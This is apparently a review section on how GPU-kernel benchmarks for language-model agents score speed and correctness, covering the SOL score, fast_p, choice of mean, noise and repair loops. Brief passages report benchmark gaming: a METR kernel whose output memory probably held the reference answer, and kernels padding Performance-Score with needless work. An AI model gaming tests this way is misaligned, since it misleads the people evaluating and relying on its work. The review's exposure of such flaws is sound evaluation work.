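$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{T_k - T_{SOL}}{T_b - T_{SOL}}} = \frac{T_b - T_{SOL}}{(T_k - T_{SOL}) + (T_b - T_{SOL})}$$

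Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a limit of 50 and a baseline of 100, so the baseline is 50 above the limit:

| Kernel's running time | Time above the limit | SOL score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 / (0 + 50) = 1 |
| 75 | 25 | 50 / (25 + 50) = 0.67 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 / (50 + 50) = 0.50 |
| 200 | 150 | 50 / (150 + 50) = 0.25 |

A kernel that matches the baseline always scores 0.5, and slower kernels score lower but never reach zero. If a kernel beats the limit, the formula gives more than 1.

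In this example, the SOL score equals the limit divided by the running time only because the baseline takes exactly twice as long as the limit. If the baseline took 550 instead of 100, a kernel with a running time of 100 would score 0.91 while still taking twice as long as the limit. A kernel can therefore have a high SOL score without being close to the limit.

### What SOL-ExecBench found

NVIDIA built SOL-ExecBench, whose timing rules and cheating checks are described in an earlier section, by having a language model extract 7,400 pieces of computation from AI models. The team then selected the benchmark's 235 problems, which are 94 single operations (L1), 82 fused sequences (L2), 33 problems in low-precision formats (Quantization) and 26 from FlashInfer-Bench. Most problems have 16 input sizes. Of the 235, 46 are backward passes, which calculate how to adjust a model during training.

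NVIDIA's agents then optimised the PyTorch reference programs, using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. The median SOL score of their solutions was 0.732. By category, the medians were 0.688 for L1, 0.761 for L2, 0.757 for Quantization and 0.789 for FlashInfer-Bench.

These scores use the original PyTorch reference as the baseline. NVIDIA then made the agents' solutions the baseline for later submissions, so by definition the same programs now score 0.5. The earlier score of 0.732 is therefore not comparable to scores on the public leaderboard.

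The agents were still far from the hardware limit. Huang and colleagues found that the agents' best running times were, on average, 10.2 times the limit for L2, 11.0 times for L1, 18.8 times for FlashInfer-Bench and 35.8 times for Quantization.

On the benchmark, a solution's speedup over the reference has a correlation of only 0.10 with its remaining distance from the hardware limit, both on logarithmic scales. Distance here is the running time divided by the limit, so a solution's speedup multiplied by its remaining distance equals the reference's distance. If every reference were equally far from its limit, the correlation would be −1. The references evidently vary a great deal in how far they are from their limits. A tenfold speedup leaves a kernel at 1.2 times the limit if the reference took 12 times the limit, but at 20 times the limit if the reference took 200 times.

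Lin and colleagues also compare both measures with the share of headroom reclaimed, which is the time a solution saved divided by the time it could have saved:

$$h = \frac{T_{ref} - T_k}{T_{ref} - T_{SOL}}$$

The SOL score had a correlation of 0.98 with this share, h, and speedup had a correlation of 0.81. The paper takes this as validation of the score, but it is very weak evidence. When the reference is also the baseline, the SOL score equals 1/(2 − h), which depends only on h and rises with it, so a high correlation follows from the formula.

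One of their supporting figures also looks wrong. They say that solutions with a speedup of 3 reclaimed anywhere from less than 0.2 to more than 0.8 of the headroom. But a kernel with this speedup has removed two thirds of the reference's running time, and the headroom is always smaller than that running time, so the kernel must have reclaimed more than two thirds of the headroom.

### How the leaderboard scores behave

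In November 2026, *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported the top scores on three of the four public leaderboards. The system, run at Amazon, uses many agents based on Claude Opus 5.5, and SOL-ExecBench accepted its kernels for all 235 problems as correct. The last column below is only a rough estimate because it divides the possible speedup by the achieved one.

| Leaderboard | SOL score | Speedup over the baseline | Speedup of a perfect kernel | Estimated time relative to the limit |
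|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.823 | 4.04 | about 10 | 2.5 |
| L2 | 0.819 | 3.62 | about 10 | 2.8 |
| Quantization | 0.910 | 9.19 | 38 | 4.1 |

Quantization has the highest SOL score even though its kernels are the furthest from the hardware limit, because its baseline is so slow compared with the limit. When the limit is tiny next to the baseline, subtracting it hardly affects the score, which is then close to s/(s + 1), where s is the speedup over the baseline. For quantization's speedup of 9.19, this gives 0.90, close to the actual 0.910.

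Qu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.91 between SOL score and speedup across 209 problems, so the two measures rank the problems in nearly the same order. This is compatible with the earlier correlation of 0.10 because that one was between speedup and the remaining distance from the limit. Together, the results suggest that the SOL score often reflects speedup more than closeness to the limit.

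The SOL score also rises more slowly as kernels get faster. If the baseline takes 38 times as long as the limit, raising the speedup from 1 to 2 lifts the score from 0.50 to 0.67, but raising it from 10 to 20 only lifts the score from 0.93 to 0.98. Qu and colleagues therefore rewarded their agents for speedup during most of the search and kept the SOL score as background information.

A low score can also be misleading, because a kernel can score low when its baseline is already fast. Matrix multiplication and closely related problems had the lowest average score of any group, 0.766. Qu and colleagues conclude that these kernels are among the furthest from the limit, but the kernels may instead have had stronger baselines. If a baseline takes 1.5 times as long as the limit and a new kernel takes 1.3 times as long as the limit, the kernel scores only 0.63, although it is much closer to the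 limit than the typical Quantization kernel, which scores 0.91. Dividing the limit by the running time, as KernelBenchX does, would rank these two kernels correctly.

### The unpublished baseline

NVIDIA publishes the baseline's running times but not its code. The times are enough to calculate a score, and for one kernel Qu and colleagues reproduced the official result to four decimal places. They also estimate that the baseline is about 2.1 times as fast as torch.compile, so a score of 0.5 is respectable.

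Without the baseline's code, outsiders can't run it on another GPU or with newer software. They also can't measure how much it gains from extra streams, which SOL-ExecBench bans for submissions.

Lin and colleagues say that NVIDIA may replace the baselines as better ones appear. This would keep the benchmark difficult, but it would also change old SOL scores, even though the hardware limit stays fixed. In the example with a limit of 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67 against a baseline of 100. If a new baseline also took 75, the same kernel would score 0.50.

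Replacing baselines also makes it harder to compare results from different months. In August 2026, *KernelArc* (2026) reported a score of 0.546 on problem 30 of L1, so its kernel was faster than the baseline. In November, the leading system's kernel for problem 30 ran at 0.96 times the baseline's speed. KernelArc's kernel may have been faster than the November one, or NVIDIA may have strengthened the baseline in the meantime. The running times in milliseconds would show which explanation is right. If a benchmark published them next to each score, readers could recalculate old results whenever the baseline changed.

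## Combining correctness and speed in one score

To compare models, a benchmark has to combine results from many tasks, and most models fail some of them. A failed kernel has no meaningful speedup, so the benchmark's designers must decide how to score failures. This decision and the choice of average can each reverse a ranking.

In an invented example, three models attempt the same ten tasks. Model A solves nine, always with kernels that run at 0.8 times the baseline's speed. Model B solves five with a speedup of 2, and model C solves one with a speedup of 10.

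| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks correct | 90% | 50% | 10% | A, B, C |
| Mean speedup of correct kernels | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | C, B, A |
| fast_1 | 0% | 50% | 10% | B, C, A |
| Geometric mean, failures count as 1 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.26 | B, C, A |
| Arithmetic mean, failures count as 1 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.90 | C, B, A |

Each model ranks first on at least one measure. Model A doesn't help a programmer who wants faster code, because all its kernels are slower than the existing ones. Model C's average of 10 is based on a single kernel.

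### fast_p

Ouyang and colleagues introduced fast_p for KernelBench because some models write a few very fast kernels and others write many slow ones. For N tasks, with s_i as the speedup on task i,

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{\text{number of tasks with a correct kernel and } s_i > p}{N}$$

Failed tasks stay in the denominator, so a model can't raise its score by solving only easy tasks. At p = 0 the speed condition has no effect, so fast_0 is the correctness rate. At p = 1 the score is the share of tasks on which the model's code was correct and ran faster than the baseline.

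Raising p shows how the speedups are distributed. In the example, model A leads at every threshold below 0.8, B leads from 0.8 until p reaches 2, and C leads from 2 until p reaches 10. Ouyang and colleagues also consider thresholds below 1 useful for training, since reaching even a fraction of PyTorch's speed can be an achievement when PyTorch calls a highly tuned library.

Real models also change rank as the threshold changes. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on speeding up 32 scientific programs. These programs run on CPUs, but the scoring problem is the same. GPT-6.1 Terra made 24 programs at least 1.25 times as fast, compared with 15 for GLM-5.2. At a threshold of 2, GLM-5.2 led by 12 programs to 8. Terra led by 6 to 4 at a threshold of 5, and GLM-5.2 led by 3 to 1 at a threshold of 10. The last two leads are only two programs each, but a single threshold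 would still give an incomplete comparison.

A fast_p score also doesn't reflect how far a kernel's speedup is above the threshold. At p = 1, a speedup of 1.01 counts as much as one of 100.

The denominator also needs checking. *CudaForge* (2025) describes its version of fast_1 as the proportion of correct kernels that beat PyTorch. Taken literally, this would give both B and C a score of 100%. The wording may just be loose, but the difference is large for any model with many failures.

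### Choosing an average

The geometric mean multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root. *KernelGenBench* uses it because a speedup is a ratio. If one kernel runs at half the baseline's speed and another at twice, the arithmetic mean is 1.25, which looks like an overall gain, while the geometric mean is 1. The benchmark averages first over each operation's test cases and then over operations, so an operation with many test cases doesn't get extra weight. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) also reports a geometric mean over tasks.

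The arithmetic mean is much more sensitive to outliers. After the first stage of training in *CUDA-L1* (2025), the model's kernels had a mean speedup of 1.14, but the median was 1.00 and three quarters of the kernels had speedups of about 1.00 or less. One kernel had a speedup of 32.7, and without it the mean would have been about 1.01.

The geometric mean is less sensitive to extreme values. For the 209 problems mentioned in the previous section, Qu and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 4.40 and a median of 3.78, although one kernel was 1,062 times as fast as its baseline. Leaving that kernel out would lower the geometric mean only to about 4.3. That kernel alone would contribute 5.1 to an arithmetic mean.

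But a very large speedup can still hide a serious slowdown in the geometric mean. *GSO* (2025), a benchmark in which agents optimise existing software, gives the example of two tests with speedups of 0.1 and 1,000. Their geometric mean is 10, even though the first test now takes ten times as long. *GSO* therefore uses the harmonic mean, which is the number of speedups divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For these two tests it is about 0.2.

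If every task takes the same time with the baseline, the harmonic mean of the speedups equals the total baseline time divided by the total time with the new code. If the baseline times differ, each speedup must be weighted in proportion to its task's baseline time for this to hold.

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) recommends choosing the mean according to what the user wants to improve. The geometric mean is right if a given percentage change matters equally on every task. It suits most kernel benchmarks, since their tasks aren't run in fixed proportions. If the kernels run in sequence as parts of one program, the total time matters, so a weighted harmonic mean is better.

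Nematallah also warns that the baseline can change a ranking based on arithmetic or harmonic means. Suppose model X's kernels take 1 and 4 milliseconds on two tasks, and model Y's take 2 milliseconds on each:

| Baseline times | X's speedups | Y's speedups | Arithmetic means | Geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms and 4 ms | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | X 2.5, Y 2.0 | X 2.0, Y 2.0 |
| 1 ms and 8 ms | 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 4 | X 1.5, Y 2.25 | X 1.41, Y 1.41 |

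The geometric mean rates the models equally against both baselines. But many kernel benchmarks average only over the tasks each model solved. The comparison can then depend on the baseline, because a new baseline may affect one model's tasks more than the other's.

### What a failure should count for

A benchmark can leave failures out of the average speedup, count them as zero or treat them as a speedup of 1. Counting them as zero doesn't work with a geometric mean, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Treating a failure as 1 assumes that the user notices the fault and keeps the old program. This is reasonable if the correctness tests are good, but if they miss the fault, the user ends up with a broken program, which is worse than no speedup.

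If only failures are counted as 1, Model A would score higher by failing more often. Its working kernels have a geometric mean speedup of 0.80, and its one failure raises this to 0.82. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting slower programs as 1. Model A then scores exactly 1, while B and C keep their scores of 1.41 and 1.26. This rule suits a user who times every kernel before adopting it, but the score doesn't show how slow the rejected kernels were.

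Their main score is the average share of running time saved, counting failures and programs that are no faster as zero. In the example, A saves nothing, B saves 25% and C saves 9%. A speedup of 2 on a task scores 0.5, a speedup of 10 scores 0.9 and a speedup of 100 scores 0.99, so like the SOL score, this score rises more slowly as programs get faster. It always ranks models in the same order as the harmonic mean of their speedups, if failures and programs that are no faster count as a speedup of 1.

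In Liu and colleagues' results, which agent comes first depends on whether agents are ranked by this score or by geometric mean speedup. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% of the running time on average and Claude Opus 5.5 saved 59.4%, but Opus had the higher geometric mean speedup, 3.94 to 3.83. Sonnet made every program at least 1.25 times as fast. Opus fell short of that on five programs but had more speedups of 10 or above. On three of those five, Anthropic's safety system stopped Opus's run, which Liu and colleagues counted as a failure. Excluding those three, Opus saved an average of 65.6% on the remaining 29 programs.

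AMD's *AgentKernelArena*, a benchmark for agents that optimise GPU kernels, scores a program by adding 20 points for compiling, 100 for being correct and 100 times its speedup. If all the failed programs in the example compile but earn nothing for speed, model A averages 182 points per task, B 170 and C 130. Model A therefore ranks first even though all its kernels are slower than the baseline. Returning a working original program unchanged would earn 220 points, more than any of the three models averages. The total is hard to interpret without its parts. AMD's evaluator also provides medians and percentiles.

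### Taking CUDABench-Score apart

Zhu and colleagues combine correctness and speed by multiplication. For each of N tasks, CUDABench-Score takes the kernel's Performance-Score, its achieved rate as a share of the rate attainable on the hardware, and replaces it with zero if the kernel fails:

$$\text{CUDABench-Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{correct kernels}} \text{Performance-Score}$$

This equals the correctness rate times the average Performance-Score of the correct kernels. Dividing the published score by the correctness rate therefore recovers that average. The table does this for one attempt per task:

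| Model | Correct, Level 1 | CUDABench-Score, Level 1 | Average of correct kernels, Level 1 | Average of correct kernels, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 40.9% | 51% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.8% | 40.2% | 47% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.0% | 40.1% | 48% | 48% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 69.8% | 35.1% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen3 Max | 76.8% | 32.1% | 42% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.2% | 31.6% | 48% | 45% |
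| MiniMax-M2.1 | 55.2% | 26.7% | 48% | 47% |

The Level 1 scores count both failed tasks and slow kernels, so a low score doesn't show how much of the GPU goes unused. GPT-5.2 falls 59.1 points short of a perfect score. Failed tasks account for 20.2 of these points, and correct kernels that run below the attainable rate account for the other 38.9. The correct kernels leave about 49% of that rate unused, which is less than the figure of about 60% that Zhu and colleagues infer from the scores.

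Similar scores can also have different causes. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 score within half a point of each other, but Qwen solves many more tasks, while DeepSeek's correct kernels use the hardware better. Claude is correct more often than GPT-5.2, and its correct kernels average 47%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.2's. Claude doesn't necessarily write slower code, since its average may include some harder tasks that GPT-5.2 failed.

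The division also explains why scores fall when the prompts give less help. Between Levels 1 and 3, GPT-5.2's score drops from 40.9% to 29.8%, but the average of its correct kernels drops only from 51% to 49%, so nearly all of the loss comes from additional failures. The data don't support the conclusion that shorter prompts make models write much slower kernels, though the score alone could suggest it.

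Multiplying the correctness rate by the mean speedup would give a less stable score. Model A would get 0.72 and models B and C would both get 1.0, because one kernel with a speedup of 10 counts as much as five with a speedup of 2. One kernel can't dominate CUDABench-Score in this way, because the score uses the share of an attainable rate, which normally can't exceed 100%. However, a kernel can raise its Performance-Score by doing unnecessary work, as explained in the previous section.

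### Reversals in published rankings

In the KernelBenchX results of Wang and colleagues, GEAK ranks highest on correctness, followed by Claude, AutoTriton and KernelAgent. The order reverses when they are ranked by the average speedup of their correct kernels. This is probably partly because each average covers a different set of tasks. KernelAgent, which has the highest average, solved only 19 tasks, while GEAK, which has the lowest, solved 54.

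Counting each failure as a speedup of 1, as if the user kept the old code, almost removes the differences between the four methods. KernelAgent's average speedup is 1.41 on the 10.8% of tasks where it succeeds, so its average over all tasks is 1 + 0.108 × 0.41, or 1.04. GEAK gets 1.05, and Claude and AutoTriton both get 1.06. These calculations assume that the published averages are arithmetic means, but geometric means would give nearly the same results.

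Under the stricter tests of Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the third-highest average speedup of seven models (0.61) but beats PyTorch on the smallest share of tasks (a fast_1 of 39.7%). Gemini 3 Flash averages only 0.48 but beats PyTorch on 42.9% of tasks. It is also correct on more tasks than Sonnet (96.8% compared with 89.9%). Gemini's average is low mainly because of its Level 1 kernels, which average 0.28. Very slow kernels matter little to a user who times each kernel and discards the slow ones, so fast_1 is more relevant to that user than average speedup.

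### How much of a difference is noise

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the larger Qwen model solved 10 of the 56 tasks and the smaller one solved 6, but the larger model beat the baseline on one task and the smaller on two. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of tasks with a speedup overlap almost completely, at about 0.05% to 10% for the larger model and 0.4% to 12% for the smaller.

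Even the gain in correctness is uncertain. In the most favourable case, the larger model solved every task the smaller model solved and four more. If the models were equally good, which of them solved each of those four tasks would be a coin toss, and the same model would solve all four one time in eight.

The usual formula for a margin of error is unsuitable for such small numbers. For one success in 56 tasks, it gives an interval from −1.7% to 5.3%, although a success rate cannot be negative. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods designed for small samples.

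KernelBench's 250 tasks are enough for a rough estimate of fast_1, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points in each direction when the score is 50%. Level 3 has only 50 tasks, so its scores are much less precise. In Zhang and colleagues' results for that level, Gemini 3.1 Pro beats PyTorch on 38% of tasks and GPT-5.5 does so on 32%, a difference of three tasks.

These margins assume that the tasks are independent, but many are variants of one another. Ouyang and colleagues found 34 convolution tasks in Level 1 that DeepSeek-V3 never solved, even with 100 attempts at each. A model that learned to write convolutions might solve many of them at once, so 100 tasks may provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated ones.

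Liu and colleagues estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, drawing 32 tasks at random from their own set, with repeats, 10,000 times. They could distinguish the two agents in only 64 of the 120 possible pairs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that the bootstrap also performs poorly on small benchmarks, so some of these 64 differences may be less certain than they appear.

Running the experiment again adds more variation. When Liu and colleagues scored the same finished programs twice, an agent's score typically changed by about 1.5 percentage points. Ten of 173 programs passed once and failed once, seven of them because their numerical error was close to the tolerance. Scores varied more when the same agent made new attempts, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview.

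Timing noise matters most for fast_1 when typical speedups are close to 1, as in KernelBenchX, where the median is 1.0008. In Ouyang and colleagues' harness, repeated timings of the same kernel varied by up to 3%. If the timings are independent, averaging 100 of them reduces the random error to about 0.3%, which is still larger than the median gain of 0.08%. A kernel with the same true speed as the baseline would count as faster about half the time.

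A threshold slightly above 1 avoids much of this problem. *CUDA-L1* counts only speedups above 1.01, and Liu and colleagues use 1.25 as their lowest target. In an earlier set of 625 correct programs, only six were within 1% of that target. But lengthening the baseline times by 1% would have given credit to 50 programs that had earned none.

### Figures to report together

A benchmark should report the correctness rate and fast_p at several thresholds for all tasks, and the median and quartiles of the correct kernels' speedups. It should also give the number of tasks used for each figure. Thresholds of 1, 1.1 and 2 would separate kernels that roughly match the baseline from those that clearly beat it. For model A, a correctness rate of 90%, a fast_1 of zero and a median speedup of 0.8 describe the results better than any single score.

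If a benchmark also needs one number for ranking, a good choice is the geometric mean of the speedups over all tasks, counting failures and slower kernels as 1. This estimates the typical speedup for a user who tests every kernel and keeps the old one when the new one fails or is slower. The benchmark should state this rule, the number of attempts per task and an uncertainty interval for the score.

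A comparison of which of two models writes faster code should also report their speedups on the tasks that both solved. This removes the advantage of solving only easy tasks, though it may leave few tasks to compare. Publishing the running time and correctness result for every task would let readers make this comparison and recalculate the score under a different rule.

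## How attempts, feedback and tools change the score

A kernel score measures a model together with its prompt, number of attempts, feedback, tools and budget. In *Correct First, Fast Second*, one small model solved between 3% and 43% of the same 30 tasks, depending on how the researchers ran it.

In single-turn generation, the simplest set-up, the model gets one prompt and writes one answer. In best-of-k sampling, it makes k separate attempts and the harness keeps the best. In a repair loop, the model receives the compiler's error message or the wrong output and tries again. An agent can also choose what to run, such as a test or a profiler.

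Best-of-k raises the speedup as well as the chance of a correct answer. Suppose half of a model's kernels run at 0.8 times the baseline's speed and half at 1.2 times. Single attempts average 1.0, but the fastest of five will run at 1.2 times about 97% of the time. A user who can test and time the kernels therefore gets a faster program from the same model.

### One small model in four set-ups

*Correct First, Fast Second* used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model that can run on a local machine, on the first ten tasks of each KernelBench level:

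| Set-up | Kernels written per task | Level 1 solved | Level 2 solved | Level 3 solved | Correct overall | Faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 13% |
| Single prompt with profiler output and advice | 1 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 43% | 27% |
| Repair loop | up to 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 10% |
| Agent | up to 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 10% |

In the second set-up, the model beat PyTorch on 8 of 30 tasks. The paper's abstract describes this set-up as "27% faster than baseline", but the 27% is that share of tasks, not a speedup.

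That set-up also added two things to the prompt at once, a list of the operations that took PyTorch the most time and advice to leave matrix multiplications and convolutions to PyTorch and fuse the small steps around them. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't make meaningful use of profiler measurements without special training. The gain from 30% to 43% doesn't refute this, because the advice alone might account for it.

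In the agent set-up, the same model alternated between analysing the task, looking up documentation, writing kernels and interpreting the test results. The first version of this agent solved only 3% of the tasks, far fewer than with the single prompt. Its instructions required custom kernels, and the model kept calling a PyTorch function with an argument that doesn't exist. The researchers rewrote the instructions to put correctness first and give the correct function call. They also had the model write four candidates per turn and submitted the best kernel from any turn, whereas the first version could replace a working kernel with a later broken one. These changes raised the score to 30%.

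The agent was the only set-up to solve any Level 2 tasks, but this result comes from three tasks and one run. It may also be due more to the number of attempts than to the division into roles. The researchers didn't test the profiler prompt with 12 attempts, which would have been the fairest comparison. They calculate that using the best set-up for each level would solve 53% of the tasks. That figure is probably too high for new tasks, because they chose the set-ups after seeing the results.

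Agents that run unattended also need a time limit. One generated kernel never finished and blocked part of the experiment for 14 hours, so the researchers began stopping every candidate after 240 seconds.

### What extra attempts add

The same researchers varied how many candidates the agent wrote in each of its three turns. With one, two, four and eight candidates per turn, it solved 1, 8, 9 and 10 tasks (3%, 27%, 30% and 33%). The jump from one task to eight is surprisingly large, because doubling the number of independent attempts can at most double the expected number of solved tasks. Luck could explain it, or better candidates in the first turn could have helped the later ones. The levelling off after two candidates is more plausible, though a single run can't show exactly where it begins.

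Ouyang and colleagues found that feedback from running and profiling the code improved results. METR ran a much larger test of this kind in February 2025, soon after the release of KernelBench. Its agent ran eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, the agent picked an earlier result, based partly on speed, and started a new attempt from there. Most models made 300 attempts per task, costing up to $35, compared with less than $1 in the original experiment. The models also received documentation and could choose among PyTorch, Triton and CUDA.

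In METR's tests, the best result on each task from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 gave an average speedup of 1.81, compared with 1.05 for the best results in the original KernelBench experiment. This means the reduction in running time rose from about 5% to 45%. METR attributes most of the gain to its agent and improved prompts, but it also removed or repaired many tasks and changed the timing method.

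METR counted the speedup on a task as 1 if no attempt beat the original code, so extra attempts could raise the score but never lower it. Timing noise can't explain much of the gain. If each measured time had a random error of 1%, the fastest-looking of 300 identical kernels would appear only about 3% faster than average. A flaw in the correctness test is a bigger risk. If 1% of attempts exploited it by accident, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts did so, and the harness might select that kernel because it appeared fast. METR inspected the solutions by hand and removed one whose output memory probably still held the reference answer.

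Performance was still improving after 200 to 300 attempts, so the models had not reached their limit. On average, optimising a task with o3-mini paid for itself after 27 hours of use on an H100. The kernels were less sophisticated than the best human ones, and the agents failed to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new requirements.

### Does repair make kernels slower?

KernelBenchX seems to show that repair can lower average speedup. Over the GEAK agent's three rounds of revision, the share of its kernels that were correct rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while their average speedup fell from 1.58 to 1.44. Wang and colleagues conclude that repeated refinement improves correctness but not performance, and "can even degrade" it.

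The fall in the average doesn't require any kernel to have become slower. Of the 176 tasks, GEAK solved 32 in the first round and 54 by the last. The 22 additional kernels only need an average speedup of about 1.24 to bring the overall average down to 1.44. The published averages for the newly correct kernels are close to this:

| Kernels | Number | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first round | 32 | 1.58 |
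| Newly correct in the second round | about 13 | 1.16 |
| Newly correct in the third round | about 9 | 1.32 |
| All correct kernels after the third round | 54 | 1.44 |

The numbers 13 and 9 are estimates that follow from the average of 1.46 for kernels that were already correct before the third round. Combining the three groups gives

$$\frac{32 \times 1.58 + 13 \times 1.16 + 9 \times 1.32}{54} \approx 1.44$$

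The newly solved tasks were probably harder to speed up, or their first correct solutions were less efficient. If a user keeps the old program whenever a kernel fails, each failure counts as a speedup of 1, and refinement raised the average speedup over all 176 tasks from about 1.11 to 1.14.

The experiment does support the weaker claim that GEAK rarely made its kernels faster. Wang and colleagues examined 352 changes between successive versions. Of these, 102 changed nothing important, 101 corrected the masks that stop threads from reading or writing in the wrong places, 65 added or removed calls to ready-made operations, and 36 fixed number formats. Few were attempts at optimisation, which is understandable because a compiler error points to a particular mistake, while a correct but slow kernel gives the model no error to fix.

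Wang and colleagues also predict that more rounds won't reverse the decline. Three rounds are too few to establish this, and METR's agent, which used speed to choose its starting points, kept finding faster kernels over hundreds of attempts.

The paper also reports two average speedups for GEAK, 1.15 in the main results table and 1.44 in the third round, although the compile and correctness rates match. The two figures may have been calculated differently, because the benchmark's software can report either the average of the tasks' speedups or the ratio of total running times, and these may differ considerably. But that wouldn't explain why GEAK's hardware efficiency also differs, at 50.0% in the main table and 53.3% in the third round. The main table may instead combine results from several of the study's six GPUs, while the analysis of the rounds may use only one. The paper confirms neither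 explanation, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of GEAK's speedup.

### Repairs that replace fast code with slow code

A model can fix a broken kernel by correcting the mistake or by replacing the whole design with a simpler and slower one. *CUDABeaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) calls the second approach "repair by degeneration". The benchmark has 213 tasks, each with a broken CUDA kernel, its error log and the commands for building and testing it. Most of the kernels are failed attempts by language models. A model gets up to five attempts to repair each kernel.

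A repair passes if its output is correct and its speed is at least a chosen fraction of a reference program's. The table shows how the pass rate changes with this speed requirement:

| Model | No speed requirement | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 33.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5% | 26.0% | 20.0% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
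| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% | 23.5% | 20.5% | 16.5% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.0% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 13.5% | 12.0% | 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 13.5% | 13.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4's score drops by 18 points when correct repairs must also reach a tenth of the reference's speed, while no other model's drops by more than two. About a third of GPT-5.4's correct repairs were therefore slower than that. It still produced the most repairs that met each speed requirement.

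The benchmark compares each repair with the reference program, not with the broken kernel, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.4 removed optimisations. The broken kernel may already have had a slow design. In 41 of the tasks, slowness was the fault to repair. If such a kernel already gave the right answer, a model could leave it unchanged and pass when speed didn't count. GPT-5.4 passed 70.7% of these tasks under that condition, its highest rate for any type of fault.

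Li and colleagues offer more direct evidence by comparing kernels that passed on the first attempt with those that passed later. About a third of the later ones were slower than the reference, and the share ranged from 9.1% to 56.2% across models. However, the loop ends when a kernel passes, so the two groups contain different tasks. The tasks that needed several attempts were probably harder, and their kernels might have been slow even without a failed first attempt. GEAK's average has the same problem.

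A better test would start with a fast, working kernel, introduce a bug and compare the repaired version's speed with the original's. *CUDABeaver* already contains 17 tasks made by breaking kernels that had passed the checks. Timing the original kernels would show how often repairs lose speed, at least in this small sample.

### Repair or a fresh start

With the same limit of five calls, a model can either keep repairing its code or start again from the original prompt each time. In *CUDABeaver*, Qwen3.6-Plus passed 23.0% of the tasks by repairing and only 13.1% by starting again. GPT-5.4 did better by starting again, with 34.7% compared with 29.1%. Switching from repairs to fresh attempts moves Qwen3.6-Plus from second place to fifth. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the fresh attempts used a higher randomness setting and the repair loop could use fewer than five calls. The loop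 stopped early if a model resubmitted earlier code or met the same error three times in a row.

The best method for GPT-5.4 also depended on the feedback. It passed 31.0% of the tasks with no feedback, 29.1% when the harness sorted the errors into categories and rewrote them, and 43.7% with the raw error output, which was well above its result with fresh starts. Qwen3.6-27B did better with the rewritten errors (19.2%) than with the raw ones (15.0%). Giving a model more of its earlier attempts didn't always help either. GPT-5.4 passed 33.3% when given only its latest attempt and 29.1% when given the last four.

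*Correct First, Fast Second* also found that rewriting errors for the model may hurt its results. Removing the role that interpreted the test results raised the number of solved tasks from 9 to 11. That difference could be chance, but in one case the role had misled the model by telling it to keep changing a kernel that was already correct.

It is still unclear why repair helps some models more than others. *Kevin* found that successive repairs worked better than separate attempts for its 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained to use feedback. *Correct First, Fast Second* suggests that repair helps only when a model can act on the feedback, which its untrained model mostly couldn't. This is plausible, but a model's strength can't be the whole explanation, because with the standard feedback in *CUDABeaver*, the strongest model gained nothing from repair, while several weaker ones improved.

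### Separating the model from its tools

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) changes one part of an agent's set-up at a time and runs both versions on the same kernels. Most comparisons of agents change several things at once, so they can't show which one mattered. The benchmark has 722 kernels from compiler tests, scientific programs and machine learning, and accepts code for CPUs and GPUs. The experiments used three open models (Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B) on an AMD chip that contains both kinds of processor. Many of the experiments used only CPU code, so their results may not apply fully to GPU kernels.

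Of 48 comparisons, six found a significant change in speed and nine a significant change in token cost. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) These are the combined results for several of the changes:

| Change to the set-up | Speed of the resulting code | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the official speed score and allow one submission | 0.88 times | 1.69 times lower |
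| Add a toolkit for measuring performance | Inconclusive | 1.21 times lower |
| Add notes on the programming language | 1.05 times, equivalent to no change | Equivalent |
| Present the task as an issue in a code repository | 0.94 times, inconclusive | Not given for all models together |
| Replace Claude Code with other agent software | 1.14 times, inconclusive | Higher for one model with OpenHands |

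Seeing the official score made the most consistent difference to the speed of the agents' code. Without it, the code was only 12% slower, perhaps because the agents could still run and time code themselves. The slowdown came mainly from losing the score, since allowing several submissions instead of one had almost no effect. Agents that could see their scores also used 69% more tokens.

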